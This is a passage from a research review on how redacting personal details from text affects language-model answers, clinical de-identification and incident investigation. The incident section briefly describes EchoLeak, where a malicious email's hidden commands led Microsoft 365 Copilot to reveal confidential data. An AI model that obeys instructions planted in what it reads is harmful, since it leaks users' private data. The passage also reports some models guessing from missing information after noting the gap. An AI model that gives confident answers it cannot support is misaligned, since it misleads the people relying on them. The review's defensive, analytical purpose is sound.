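|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Answering from retrieved documents | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.82 → 0.38 | −48 to −22 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.71 → 0.61 | −10 to −3 |
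| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.87 → 0.83 | −7 to −3 |
| IFEval | Following complex instructions | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.83 → 0.79 | −5 to −1 |
| WMT 2014 | English-to-German translation | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.30 → 0.27 | −5 to −1 |
| ARC | School science | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.95 → 0.91 | −5 to +2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning puzzles | 0.24 → 0.21 | 0.23 → 0.19 | −4 to 0 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.82 → 0.78 | −4 to 0 |
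| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.73 | −3 to +2 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.72 → 0.70 | −2 to 0 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.74 | −1 to +8 |

Redaction lowered scores fairly little except on the RGB benchmark. The average drop across all eleven benchmarks ranges from 2.3 points for Teuken to 6.9 for Qwen. Without RGB, it would range from 0.3 to 3.2 points.

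The reason RGB scores collapse is unclear. Each question comes with documents, some of them irrelevant, and the model has to find the answer in them. In principle, a model could still do this after redaction, because copying the right placeholder counts as a correct answer. Deußer and colleagues suggest that abstract labels make it harder to combine information from several documents. Two other explanations seem plausible. Removing real names may prevent the model from checking a document against what it already knows, or from answering from memory. The redactor may also give the same thing two labels, for example one for "US" and another for "United States", which would break the link between the question and the document that answers it. The study doesn't separate the effects of these possible causes.

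The number of identifiers doesn't explain the collapse either. MuSR questions contain 67 mentions of identifiers on average, not many fewer than RGB's 79, yet MuSR scores barely changed. Those 67 mentions refer to only about nine different people, places and things, compared with 35 in RGB. MuSR's stories, such as murder mysteries, are also fictional, so a suspect's name serves only to distinguish that suspect from the others, and a numbered placeholder does that equally well.

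Deußer and colleagues conclude that redaction hurts more capable models more because they rely more on specific names. That may be right, but RGB alone accounts for about 60% of the total loss for both GPT-4o mini and Qwen. Weak models also have less to lose. Teuken, for example, already scored zero on ARC before redaction. The conclusion is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that larger models mostly needed fewer identifying details, because Zhou and colleagues kept the few details that mattered, while Deußer and colleagues' redactor removed everything it detected.

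Telling the model that some context might be missing made no consistent difference. GPT-4o mini scored about the same on redacted MedQA, MuSR and RGB questions with a short warning before the question, a long one, or none.

### What goes wrong in individual answers

A score can fall because a fact is missing, two people have become indistinguishable, the model reasoned badly, or the scoring was wrong. The study's example questions include all of these causes except indistinguishable people, which appears in the comparison of redaction methods.

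One question was which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science. The redactor replaced "Europe" with a placeholder, so the prompt no longer identified the continent. The model answered "COUNTRY NAME", a label it made up.

The model got the solar eclipse question wrong once placeholders had replaced "Earth" and "Sun", which looks like the same problem. The redactor left "the Moon" in, and only one of the four options had the Moon blocking one thing from another, so anyone who knows what a solar eclipse is could still have picked it. A stronger model would probably have done so too. Deußer and colleagues instead take the error to show that redaction can make the right answer impossible to identify.

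In the euro question, redaction removed the two prices. The model still wrote that a euro now cost more dollars, which happened to be true, but then concluded that the euro had fallen. A higher dollar price means the euro had risen, so this error came from the model's reasoning, not from the redaction.

Lost distinctions explain much of the gap between redaction methods. GPT-4o mini's scores on MuSR were:

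| Version of the text | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.73 |
| Numbered placeholders | 0.70 |
| Type labels such as [CITY], which the study calls generalisation | 0.58 |
| Blanking | 0.52 |

A murder mystery is hard to solve if all the suspects have the same name. The loss from numbered placeholders may not be real. In the study's main results, the same model scored 0.70 on the original questions, and with 375 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 2.4 points. The falls of 15 and 21 points are much too large to be noise, though some of each may come from scoring, because software can't turn "[CITY]" back into "London" and the scoring scripts check for the original names.

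Scoring can also make redaction look helpful when the model's choice hasn't changed. In a question about the Mars rover Spirit, the model chose option D with both the original and the redacted text. It got no credit with the original text, where it wrote the option out in full, but got credit with the redacted text, where it wrote only the letter. Formatting probably affects the totals too. Gemma scored 0.94 on medical exam questions and 0.00 on HellaSwag's common-sense questions, a gap that is hard to explain by ability.

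*LLM-FACETS* (2026) points out that scores based on word overlap with a reference text fall if the answer contains placeholders and the reference contains real names, even if the answer is otherwise perfect. An organisation that compares a model's performance before and after redaction should restore the names in the answers before scoring them, or redact the reference in the same way.

### Old models and public facts

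All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle placeholders better. Many of the redacted details, such as "Earth", are public knowledge that nobody would need to hide. The redactor also caused some of the loss by making mistakes. Its reported recall and F1 imply a precision of about 85%, so roughly one in seven items it removed was not an identifier. In one medical question, it labelled three classes of protein as products and replaced "his wife" with "Azalea Kahler".

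Losses were much smaller in a test that hid only private details. In *MemPrivacy*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that store facts about a user in the cloud and look them up in later conversations. A small model on the user's device replaces private details with numbered placeholders that show their type, such as EMAIL-1. The cloud model, GPT-4.1, stores the text and answers questions about it using the placeholders, and the device then restores the original details. This lowered performance by at most 1.6% across three memory systems.

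The task resembles RGB's, since the model has to find an answer in stored text, but the loss is much smaller. The tests differ in too many ways to say exactly why. GPT-4.1 is a stronger model than GPT-4o mini, and the software does not redact most public facts. It also uses one key table across all conversations, so the same email address is always replaced with the same placeholder, such as EMAIL-1. For an organisation deciding whether to use placeholders, this test is probably a better guide than RGB because it redacts the kind of detail that people want to hide.

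### Which tasks depend on the hidden details

An earlier study, *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (2024), shows how much the loss varies by task. Pal, Bhargava and colleagues replaced every name with the same NAME label and used similar labels for places, dates and other details. For the tasks with the largest losses, they then tried a weaker redaction that kept the details the task needed. The table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy.

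| Task | Original | Everything redacted | Needed details kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 95.8% | 95.5% | Not tested |
| Reading passages and reasoning about numbers | 92.1% | 54.2% | 79.3% |
| School maths word problems | 96.9% | 44.6% | 90.1% |
| Date puzzles | 92.8% | 40.6% | 86.3% |
| Tracking swaps among seven people | 100% | 4.8% | 93% |

The last column shows which details mattered, but it doesn't show that protecting privacy has little effect on accuracy. In the swapping puzzles, the weaker redaction removed places, organisations and dates but kept all the names, so it would have done very little for an organisation that wanted to protect those seven people. The maths problems are more encouraging, because the weaker redaction did remove the names there and accuracy still recovered to 90%. The name of the person buying apples doesn't affect how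 many are left, unless the problem involves several buyers.

Redaction usually has little effect on how well models sort whole documents into categories. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained three classifiers to predict violations from the text of European Court of Human Rights cases. They then tested the classifiers on redacted versions of cases that averaged 86 identifiers each. The best classifier scored 0.86 both on the original text and on text redacted with type labels. Across all three classifiers and all three redaction methods, the largest drop was three points. Redaction also had little effect on sorting doctors' remarks by purpose.

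This makes sense because whether a state violated somebody's rights depends mostly on what happened, not who it happened to. But Saha and colleagues present Redakto as a tool for cleaning text before it goes to a chatbot, and their tests don't cover that use. A chatbot may have to identify who did what and when, while a classifier only has to choose a category.

Training on redacted text can help too. Pal and colleagues trained a small model, BART, to tell whether two questions mean the same thing. It was right 90.4% of the time on ordinary text. On redacted text, it was right 83.8% of the time after training on ordinary text and 88.5% after training on redacted text. Few organisations can retrain the large commercial models they use, but those that run their own small model could train it this way.

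### Free-form answers

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) compared whole answers instead of multiple-choice scores. A small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, answered invented prompts with and without redaction, then judged which of its own answers better addressed the user's question. It preferred the answer to the unredacted prompt 78% of the time for text full of personal details, and 80% of the time for configuration files containing passwords and keys. Each figure comes from 50 prompts, so the true rate for personal details could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 87%. A different small model, judging 20 pairs, preferred the answer to the unredacted prompt at a similar rate, 75%.

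Agyemang and colleagues call this loss modest, but a preference rate doesn't measure how much worse an answer is. A judge that slightly prefers a real name to "PERSON-1" could produce the same 78% as a judge that finds the redacted answers useless. The paper doesn't mention restoring the names before judging. If the judge saw placeholders, some of the preference may have been about how the answers looked.

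Redaction that goes beyond personal identifiers can remove much more of what a model needs. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026), which is separate from RedactionBench, tested 11 models on enforcing confidentiality policies, such as one that protects financial terms. Its 514 texts are mostly emails from Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. The researchers broke the texts into 8,053 single facts and had GPT-4.1-mini check which ones a reader could still infer after redaction.

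Masking sensitive words removed 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts, depending on the model, and kept 73% to 85% of the other facts. Rewriting the text removed more of both. GPT-5-mini removed the most sensitive facts, 80.9%, by rewriting each text twice, but it kept only 37.6% of the others.

RedacBench measures what remains in the text, not how well a model answers from it, but a model can't use a fact that has been removed. If a question depends on three harmless facts, and each independently has a 37.6% chance of surviving, the chance that all three survive is about 5%. If each has an 80.2% chance, as when GPT-5 masked words, the chance that all three survive is about 52%. Related facts probably tend to survive or disappear together, so the real chances should be somewhat higher.

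Rewriting can also add facts that the original text doesn't support. When GPT-4.1 did the rewriting, 3.36% of the facts in the result were unsupported. That figure includes deliberate substitutions, such as "Alice" for "Patti", so the share of accidental inventions is probably lower. The model that reads the rewritten text still can't distinguish invented facts from real ones.

### When a model declines and when it guesses

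If redaction has removed information a model needs, the model can output that the information is missing, or it can guess. Accuracy scores don't show which it did. Suppose redaction makes 40 out of 100 four-option questions unanswerable, and a model gets the other 60 right. If it declines to answer the 40, it scores 60%. If it guesses, it scores about 70% and gives 30 wrong answers. The guessing model scores higher, but most doctors would rather use the one that declines to answer.

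On one redacted puzzle that Pal and colleagues present, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o pointed out that information was missing and gave no answer. Mistral 7B made up values for the identical NAME labels, reasoned from them and happened to reach the right answer.

The paper doesn't report how often each model did this, but the scores on the swapping puzzles fit the same pattern. With seven people, random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Mistral scored 12.8%, Claude 4.8% and GPT-4o 0%. With five people, guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the models scored 18%, 8.8% and 4%, respectively. Guessing alone is unlikely to produce scores as low as Claude's and GPT-4o's, so those two presumably declined most of the questions, while Mistral guessed. A small fall in accuracy after redaction may therefore mean that a model reasons well with missing information, or only that it guesses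 when information is missing.

A model can also point out that information is missing and still guess. In the medical question with only one legible option, the model wrote that it couldn't verify the answer without knowing what the placeholders stood for, but chose that option anyway. The multiple-choice format probably made a guess more likely.

None of these studies counts refusals, so there is little evidence on when models decline to answer, but the examples suggest that it depends partly on how visible the gap is. Seven identical labels make a puzzle obviously unsolvable. Numbered placeholders look more like ordinary values, so a sentence saying that the euro traded at one placeholder yesterday and another today seems complete. Surrogates leave no visible gap, so a false date gives even a very cautious model no reason to ask about it.

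One option is to tell the model which kinds of detail the redactor removed and let it ask for them. Given the referral letter with placeholders, the model could then reply that it needs to know JOB-1 to rule out a toxic exposure at work. Deußer and colleagues' results don't show whether this would work, because neither of the warnings they tried gave the model the option to decline or ask a question. With that omission and an instruction to give the most accurate answer possible, both warnings may have encouraged guessing.

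### Placeholders that don't come back

A correct answer is of little use if the software can't put the names back. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured how often restoration fails. Two models that can run on a desktop computer, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, each wrote a summary and a reply for 190 invented documents in UK English and 190 in Russian, including contracts, business letters and discharge summaries. Beskorovainyi wrote both the redaction software and the test, but published the final documents and scoring rules before running the test and reported the results that missed the target.

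In English, restoration worked almost perfectly. The models altered 65 placeholders, and the software recognised all of them. The automatic check flagged one failure in 760 answers, and that turned out to be an error in the check.

Russian was harder because names change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so the software has to restore the right form as well as the right name. With the worse of the two models, it got 94.6% of the names right, and about a quarter of the answers had at least one name wrong. Most of the errors were surnames in the wrong form, such as the plural Kharitony instead of Kharitonov. Earlier versions of the check accepted these plurals and would have scored restoration of all Russian placeholders at 99.8% or higher, compared with 98.9% in the final version.

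If a model alters a placeholder, the software may still be able to restore the original text, depending on how strictly it matches placeholders. Beskorovainyi also tested pii-guard, an open-source Russian tool whose placeholders are tags with several parts. In one answer, Gemma omitted a slash from each of 29 tags, and the tool restored none of them. A more tolerant parser restored all 29.

When Qwen followed pii-guard's own instructions, 25 of its 40 answers contained no placeholders, because it had described the hidden details in words or left them out. No parser can fix this, since these answers contain nothing to restore. They also don't count as restoration failures, so the tool still scored 99.8% for restoration.

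Some models also invent placeholders. Qwen did so 106 times in its 760 answers with Beskorovainyi's software, while Gemma never did. In most of the saved examples, Qwen was replying to a certificate and used ORG_2 for a second organisation that the document didn't mention. The key table has no value for an invented placeholder, so the user sees the placeholder itself.

*PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately leaves any doubtful placeholder unrestored. The software restores a placeholder only if its number is in the key table and it passes further checks, so a malformed or invented one can't be replaced with somebody's real details. This seems right where the software would have to guess whom a placeholder refers to, because a user will notice "PERSON_3" in a letter but may not notice the wrong name. But if a placeholder is only missing a slash or bracket, and its type and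 number are intact, restoring the value carries little risk.

The worst fault Beskorovainyi found was in an early version of the redactor, which gave people with the same surname the same placeholder. This turned a landlord and a tenant into one party, so the software could restore the wrong person's name. The restoration check would have missed the error because it tests only whether the right value appears somewhere in the answer, not whether it is in the right place.

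### Placeholders in tool calls

Placeholders can cause errors in more places when the model is an agent, because an agent passes them to other software as well as to the user. None of these studies measured errors in tool calls, but several possible errors follow from how the systems work.

Suppose Dr. Pryce asks an agent to book another blood test for Marian Tolley, who is PERSON-2 in the redacted letter. If the software restores names only in the final answer, the booking tool receives "PERSON-2", finds no such patient and returns an error. The agent might then report that Tolley isn't registered at the clinic.

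Restoring the name before each tool call solves that problem, but the booking tool's reply then contains her real name. The software has to redact the reply with the same key table before the model reads it. If the software starts a new table, she may become PERSON-1, which is Dr. Nasser's placeholder in the letter. The agent could then send her appointment details to the specialist, or his reply to her.

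How long the software keeps the key table therefore matters more for agents than for single questions. Agyemang and colleagues' software keeps the table in memory for one request and then discards it. This is good for privacy but risks this confusion if each step of an agent's task is a separate request. Chen and colleagues keep a permanent table on the user's device, which avoids the problem but requires protecting a growing list of the user's private details.

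Some tools also need the real value. An agent asked to book a test two weeks after DATE-3 can't work out the day, and a calendar that accepts only real dates would reject the placeholder. Exact matching, which Agyemang and colleagues use to restore the original values, fails if the agent changes a placeholder, for instance by lowercasing it to build a web address. Such faults may partly explain Salesforce's finding that redaction interfered with its agents' planning.

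Redakto can also run as a tool that an assistant calls to redact text. If the assistant is a cloud model and the user pastes the text into the chat, the provider receives the original before redaction begins.

Surrogates would pass many of the checks that placeholders fail, but this can make the errors worse. A calendar will accept a false date and book the wrong day. A messaging tool will accept a false phone number, and if that number belongs to someone, a stranger will receive Marian Tolley's test results.

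## Clinical text: what de-identification does to the medical content

De-identification removes some medical facts in error, as when software mistakes a disease's name for a surname. It deliberately removes others, such as a patient's age or the date of a test, because they can identify the patient. These details can also affect the diagnosis, and a better detector removes more of them even though it makes fewer errors.

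### Diseases that look like surnames

Many diseases and devices are named after people. Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024), in *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, give the example of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction often caused by a drug. "Johnson" is part of the diagnosis there but a patient's name in "Mr Johnson". Deleger, Molnar and colleagues (2012), in *Large-scale evaluation of automated clinical note de-identification*, describe a detector at Cincinnati Children's Hospital that mistook the "Sheehy" in "Sheehy tube" for a person and pain scores such as "2/10" for dates.

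Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus*, measured how often their own software, which replaces identifiers with surrogates, alters medical content it should leave alone. They ran it on 500 synthetic Greek discharge notes containing 6,747 medical items, and it altered 190 of them (2.8%). These included 108 drug names and 35 of the 177 eponyms (medical terms named after people), but only one of the 993 diagnoses.

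These errors are hard to notice because the software replaces the medical term with a false name. A patient with Stevens-Johnson syndrome might appear to have "Stevens-Holt syndrome", which doesn't exist. Rorris and colleagues point out that the software never turns one drug into another, because it draws its substitutes from lists of names and places.

How much medical content de-identification removes from an archive depends partly on how many names the archive contains. Meldau and colleagues ran a name detector on 5,042 reports to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which collects suspected side effects of medicines. The detector removed something other than a name from 156 reports, and about a fifth of those lost clinically relevant information, or about 1 in 160 of all the reports. But only 71 of the 5,042 reports contained any names. A hospital letter usually names several people, so this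 low rate probably doesn't apply to letters.

Language models also remove medical details that don't look like names. In one of the prompts for their cancer notes, Palacios and colleagues told the model not to remove clock times, laboratory values, drug doses, ages under 90, abbreviations, or relationship words such as "mother", which may be part of a family history.

### Measuring the lost information

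*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare et al., 2025) reviews eight papers that used generative language models to de-identify clinical notes. The papers used different notes and reported different measures, so their results are hard to compare. GPT-4's reported accuracy, for example, ranged from 41% to 99% on versions of the same test collection. Two papers reported only accuracy, which is misleading because most words in a note are not identifiers. In Aghakasiri and colleagues' tests, Presidio was 92% accurate on discharge summaries even though two-thirds of what it removed was harmless. They found only one earlier paper, by Pissarra and colleagues, that had measured how much medical information survived de-identification.

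To see how the mistakes affected medical content, the team ran several tools on 204 referral letters to rheumatologists in Alberta and 2,000 American discharge summaries. They took 500 false positives from each of three tools on each set of notes. A computer scientist and a physician judged whether each false positive had changed clinically relevant information. Physicians then rated a change as high severity if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

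The last column of the table is the share of false positives that were clinically relevant, multiplied by the tool's total number of false positives and divided by the number of notes.

| Notes | Tool | Precision | Clinically relevant, out of 500 | High severity, out of 500 | Clinically relevant changes per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta letters | Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 89 | 67 | About 2 |
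| Alberta letters | Deidentify, adapted | 25% | 22 | 15 | About 4 |
| Alberta letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 19% | 14 | 10 | About 4 |
| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 252 | 195 | About 13 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 79% | 444 | 387 | About 14 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 89% | 263 | 218 | About 4 |

Llama probably did about half as much damage per Alberta letter as the other two tools. More of its 500 sampled mistakes mattered, but it made far fewer mistakes overall. The estimates for the other two are rough because they are based on 22 and 14 cases.

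Precision is a poor guide to this damage because it counts every wrong removal equally. On the Alberta letters, most of the other two tools' mistakes were removals of doctors' and clinics' details, which the researchers had chosen to keep but which rarely affect treatment. Removing "stop" from "stop smoking" also counts as one mistake, although it reverses the advice. Recall doesn't count wrong removals at all.

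The clinically relevant changes also included "corrected" drug names. This is a particular risk with generative tools because they regenerate the whole note. A classifier can delete a misspelt drug name, but it can't replace it with another drug's name.

Having physicians check every removal is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the job. Pissarra and colleagues had a model predict ICD-10 codes, the international codes for diagnoses, from the note before and after de-identification. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of codes, the score is

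$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the original note yields four codes and the redacted note yields three of them, the score is 0.75. But a changed dose or a missing occupation usually leaves the codes the same, so the score does not reflect it.

Aghakasiri and colleagues propose a different metric, called CIRE. Their software aligns the two versions of a note, splits them into stretches of 20 tokens, and uses Llama to check whether each stretch has lost or changed anything clinically meaningful. Changing "ferric maltol", an iron medicine, to "maltol" counts as a meaningful change. The score is the share of stretches with no such change. The three tools scored between 90% and 95% on the Alberta letters.

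CIRE agreed with human judgements better than the older code-based score did. On the Alberta letters, its correlation with them was 0.78, compared with −0.34 for the code-based score. On the discharge summaries, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.04. The comparison used only 20 notes, though, and CIRE raises many false alarms. Only 11% of the changes it flagged in the discharge summaries that Llama had redacted were real.

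CIRE also excludes some losses by design, because its prompt classes most dates and all facility names as clinically irrelevant. If software blanked every date in Dr. Pryce's letter, CIRE would probably count no loss, even though the fourteen-day gap would be gone. Similarly, a doctor can learn something about a patient's history from "transferred from the regional burns unit" that is lost in "transferred from [HOSPITAL]". Zambare and colleagues use a prompt with the same exclusion for facilities, so their test can't measure this loss either.

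### Why diagnoses survive when ages do not

*Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, published in August 2026, tested whether models could still extract medical facts from 250 Spanish case reports after de-identification. Three small, locally run models read each report and answered whether the patient had a diagnosis in each of eight ICD-10 chapters, which are broad groups such as diseases of the circulatory system. They also had to identify the patient's age group. The table gives the range of changes in accuracy across the three models.

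| Method | Diagnosis chapter, in points | Age group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial surrogate tool | −0.2 to +0.5 | −2.4 to +2.0 |
| Redaction with asterisks | −0.3 to 0.0 | −7.3 to −5.2 |
| Random surrogates | −0.4 to +0.2 | −23.0 to −14.1 |

The two columns are consistent because the answers depend on different parts of the report. A case report spends many sentences on the illness, describing symptoms, test results and treatment, and a name or date rarely affects which chapter the report belongs to. The patient's age may appear only once or twice, in the words that the software changes.

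Random surrogates do more damage than redaction because a false age or date leaves no visible gap. If the age is redacted, a model can still estimate it from a mention of retirement or pregnancy.

Diagnosis chapters are too broad to show whether a false age would affect treatment. Marian Tolley has a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL. Doctors commonly estimate kidney function from creatinine, age and sex, and for her the standard formula is

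$$\text{eGFR} = 142 \times \left(\frac{2.1}{0.7}\right)^{-1.2} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}} \times 1.012$$

At her real age of 61, the result is about 26, which is below 30 and so counts as severely reduced kidney function. If a surrogate made her 31, the result would be about 32, which is in a milder category. Both versions of the patient have a kidney problem, so a test of diagnosis chapters would find no difference.

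The study probably understates the effect of full redaction. The commercial tool replaced only 52% of the identifiers in these reports, and the other two methods changed only the items that the commercial tool chose. Many ages therefore stayed in the text under all three methods. The researchers work for Custodian Labs, which makes the commercial tool, although they published the tool's low coverage along with its good results.

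American hospitals can avoid much of this loss, because Safe Harbor lets ages under 90 stay.

### Shifted dates and missed dates

Dates are harder to preserve, and the surrogate study did not test what happens when software shifts them. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) describes a Stanford system that shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount. In a test on 2,000 synthetic values, the system preserved every interval between dates exactly.

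But the system can shift only the dates that its detector finds. Suppose it moves Dr. Pryce's dates 98 days earlier but misses the date of the blood test. The letter would then show Marian Tolley starting lisinopril on November 26, 2025 and having the test on March 18, 2026. A gap of 112 days instead of 14 would make the drug look like a less likely cause. If the system had moved the dates 98 days later instead, the test would seem to come before the drug.

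The Stanford detector found 94% of dates in Stanford's own notes and 85% in an outside collection. If the misses are independent, the chance that the software shifts one of two dates but not the other is

$$2r(1-r)$$

where $r$ is the detector's recall for dates. That is 11% for the Stanford notes and 26% for the outside ones. Both are probably overestimates, because misses tend to cluster and the scoring can count a partly marked date as missed. Still, a missed date is a bigger problem here than under blanking. With blanking, a missed date exposes a true detail about the patient. With shifting, it also creates a false interval that looks real.

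### Tasks that tolerate redaction

Before today's language models, researchers mostly found that de-identification did little harm to medical text. In a 2014 study by Meystre and colleagues, which Rorris and colleagues summarise, about 2.6% of the clinical information overlapped fully or partly with text that the de-identification software had removed. Software that searches notes for medical concepts found 1.2% to 3% fewer of them in the de-identified notes.

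Deleger and colleagues tested how well software could extract the names of medicines from 1,655 notes before and after de-identification. Its F1 was 92.6% on the original notes and between 92.5% and 92.8% on the de-identified versions. The researchers retrained the software on each version, so it could adapt to the changes. The task also depends little on who the patient is, because a drug's name is usually recognisable from the words around it.

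Training on de-identified notes seems to work well too. In *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?*, Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller (2022) replaced identifiers in the training notes of six medical datasets with "XXXX", then tested the models on original notes. Performance changed by −1.2% to +1.6%. Vakili and colleagues (2022), cited in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, trained a BERT model on Swedish notes with surrogates and found no drop in performance on six tasks.

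These results are encouraging for hospitals that want to share notes for training, but they are weaker evidence about how redaction affects answers about individual patients. A drug's name will appear many times in a training set of thousands of notes, so losing it from a few hardly matters. But if a doctor asks a model about one patient and the redactor has removed the drug from that patient's note, the model may have no other source for that information.

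### Tasks that do not, and tasks nobody has tested

Models perform worse when de-identification alters the words that contain the answer. When Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues masked every number in the training notes, performance fell by 5.1% on a dataset that requires models to identify details such as the dose and strength of a medicine. Few redactors would remove every number, but a detector that mistakes doses for identifiers causes a similar, smaller loss.

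Heavy rewriting of clinical notes can erase the connection between a drug and its side effects. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026) tested methods that add random noise to the text to protect patients. The goal was to train a model to judge whether a drug had caused a disorder. At some of the stronger privacy settings, fewer than ten labelled pairs of drug and disorder survived in the notes, too few to train the model.

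Another approach is to decide in advance which facts the analysis needs. *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* describes a Japanese system that generates a new text containing only what its rules class as non-identifying and necessary. This should work well for questions the designers anticipated, but it is riskier for finding an unexpected side effect, because nobody knows beforehand which details will matter.

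None of these studies tested whether a model can build a correct timeline from years of de-identified notes, summarise them safely or give sound treatment advice. The closest evidence on advice comes from medical exam questions, where numbered placeholders lowered scores by three to seven points. But a real record spreads the relevant facts over many documents and dates instead of putting them in one paragraph, as an exam question does.

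Some hospitals already use models for similar work. The Spanish hospital described earlier has a model draft discharge reports from text without identifiers, and the Taiwanese one has a model assess anaesthetic risk. A useful test would give a model the original and de-identified versions of the same records and have doctors compare the results without knowing which was which. The doctors would need the original records to catch redaction errors. If the redactor had mistaken a drug for a surname, the summary would leave the drug out, and a doctor with only the redacted notes would see nothing wrong.

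## What incident investigators need and what redacted logs leave out

When a model's answer harms someone, an investigator has to work out why from the surviving records. If software has redacted those records, they may lack the detail that explains the harm, and sometimes nothing in them shows that it was removed.

### The records an investigation depends on

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of incidents into three groups. Some lie in the system, such as its training or the software around the model. Others lie in the context, such as an unclear request or a web page with malicious instructions. The rest are errors in handling the task, such as overlooking or misreading an input. To tell these apart, investigators need three kinds of record:

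- Activity logs contain every prompt, the outside information the model read, its written reasoning, and its answers and actions, along with timestamps and identifiers for users and sessions.
- System documentation gives the exact model version, its settings and any recent changes. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the model.
- Tool information covers which tools the agent could use, what it asked them to do, what they returned and any errors.

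The paper's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers use a malicious email to trick the assistant into revealing confidential data. Public information showed that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the email's hidden commands for the user's request or had told them apart and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. Even the reasoning is imperfect evidence, because what a model writes doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

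Ezell and colleagues propose two levels of access. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, or only the parts that aren't sensitive. Developers would keep complete logs for a default period and give them to investigators if an incident merited it. Developers couldn't keep these logs for customers whose agreements forbid storing any data. Salesforce relies on such agreements for its agents, so anyone investigating an incident with those agents would depend on whatever Salesforce and its customers had logged.

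The paper also recommends logging the inputs and outputs of each software component around the model. A redactor is one of those components, and its input is the original text, so following the advice literally would log the information the redactor was supposed to keep out.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to extend the list for attacks on agents. It recommends that organisations keep a tamper-proof copy of everything the model read, because an attacker's text may exist only briefly during a run. It also recommends that they record every change to an agent's memory and whose permissions the agent used for each tool call.

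The paper distinguishes what an organisation should log from what it should disclose, because an attacker could cause an incident just to force a company to publish confidential information in the resulting report. It suggests different levels of detail for the public, for people trying to reproduce the fault, and for courts. Public reports would use broad categories instead of a narrative. The paper points to European aviation, where both reporting and de-identification are mandatory. The comparison is limited because a date in a prompt may well explain why a model gave the wrong answer, while a pilot's name rarely explains why an engine failed.

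*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) asks organisations to record enough to trace what led to an incident, while minimising and pseudonymising personal data. It acknowledges that these aims conflict and leaves each organisation to balance them according to the risk. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't help much with deciding whether to redact the dates in a log.

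### Four questions to ask of a record

It helps to ask whether a record lets investigators determine what the model read, trace the fault to the input or the model, identify who else the fault affected, and replay the run. The answers below follow from how each kind of record is made, not from experiments.

| Question | Redacted before the model | Redacted only in the log | Redacted only at disclosure |
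|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model read? | The log shows it exactly | The log shows part of it | The original log shows it, but the outsider's copy doesn't |
| Input or model? | The log can reveal a model error, but not whether redaction caused it | Often impossible to tell | Anyone with the original can investigate |
| Who else? | Requires a key table or another link to the people | Requires identifiers that the log kept | The organisation can look, but the outsider usually can't |
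| Can investigators replay it? | Yes, with the redacted prompt | No, unless another copy of the prompt exists | Yes, with the original log |

The first column assumes that the log holds the same text the model read. But Amazon's Bedrock service can mask a prompt for the model and still log the original. An investigator reading that log might blame the model for ignoring a date it never received. A log therefore needs to record whether and when redaction happened.

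### A harmful answer about Marian Tolley

Suppose Dr. Nasser's clinic uses a model to draft replies to referral letters. The draft reply about Marian Tolley states that her creatinine was high before she started lisinopril, so the drug can't be the cause and she should keep taking it. Nobody catches the mistake. Two weeks later she is in hospital with dangerously high potassium, which lisinopril can cause when the kidneys work poorly.

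In the first version of this case, software replaced each date in the letter with a separately chosen surrogate before the model read it. In the log, she started the drug on September 9, 2025 and had the test on June 2, 2025. The log accurately records what the model read, and it shows that the model was largely not at fault, because its answer follows from those dates. But the log can't show that the redactor reversed the order of the two events. An investigator who didn't know the dates were false might blame Dr. Pryce for a muddled letter, or decide that the answer was right.

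The original letter would settle the matter, but someone needs the key table or some other link to match it to a log entry about a woman called Joyce Amery.

Numbered placeholders would leave better evidence here. The log would show that the model saw only DATE-2 and DATE-3, so it had no basis for putting the test first. The investigator could then fault the model for guessing and also suspect that redaction had contributed to the error. The log still wouldn't show whether the model would have answered correctly with the real dates.

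In the second version, the model read the original letter and software blanked the dates only in the log. There are now two plausible explanations: the model misread correct dates, or Dr. Pryce typed "March 24" instead of "March 4" for the first dose, which would put that dose after the March 18 test. The blanked log would be the same in either case, so investigators can't use it to tell which happened.

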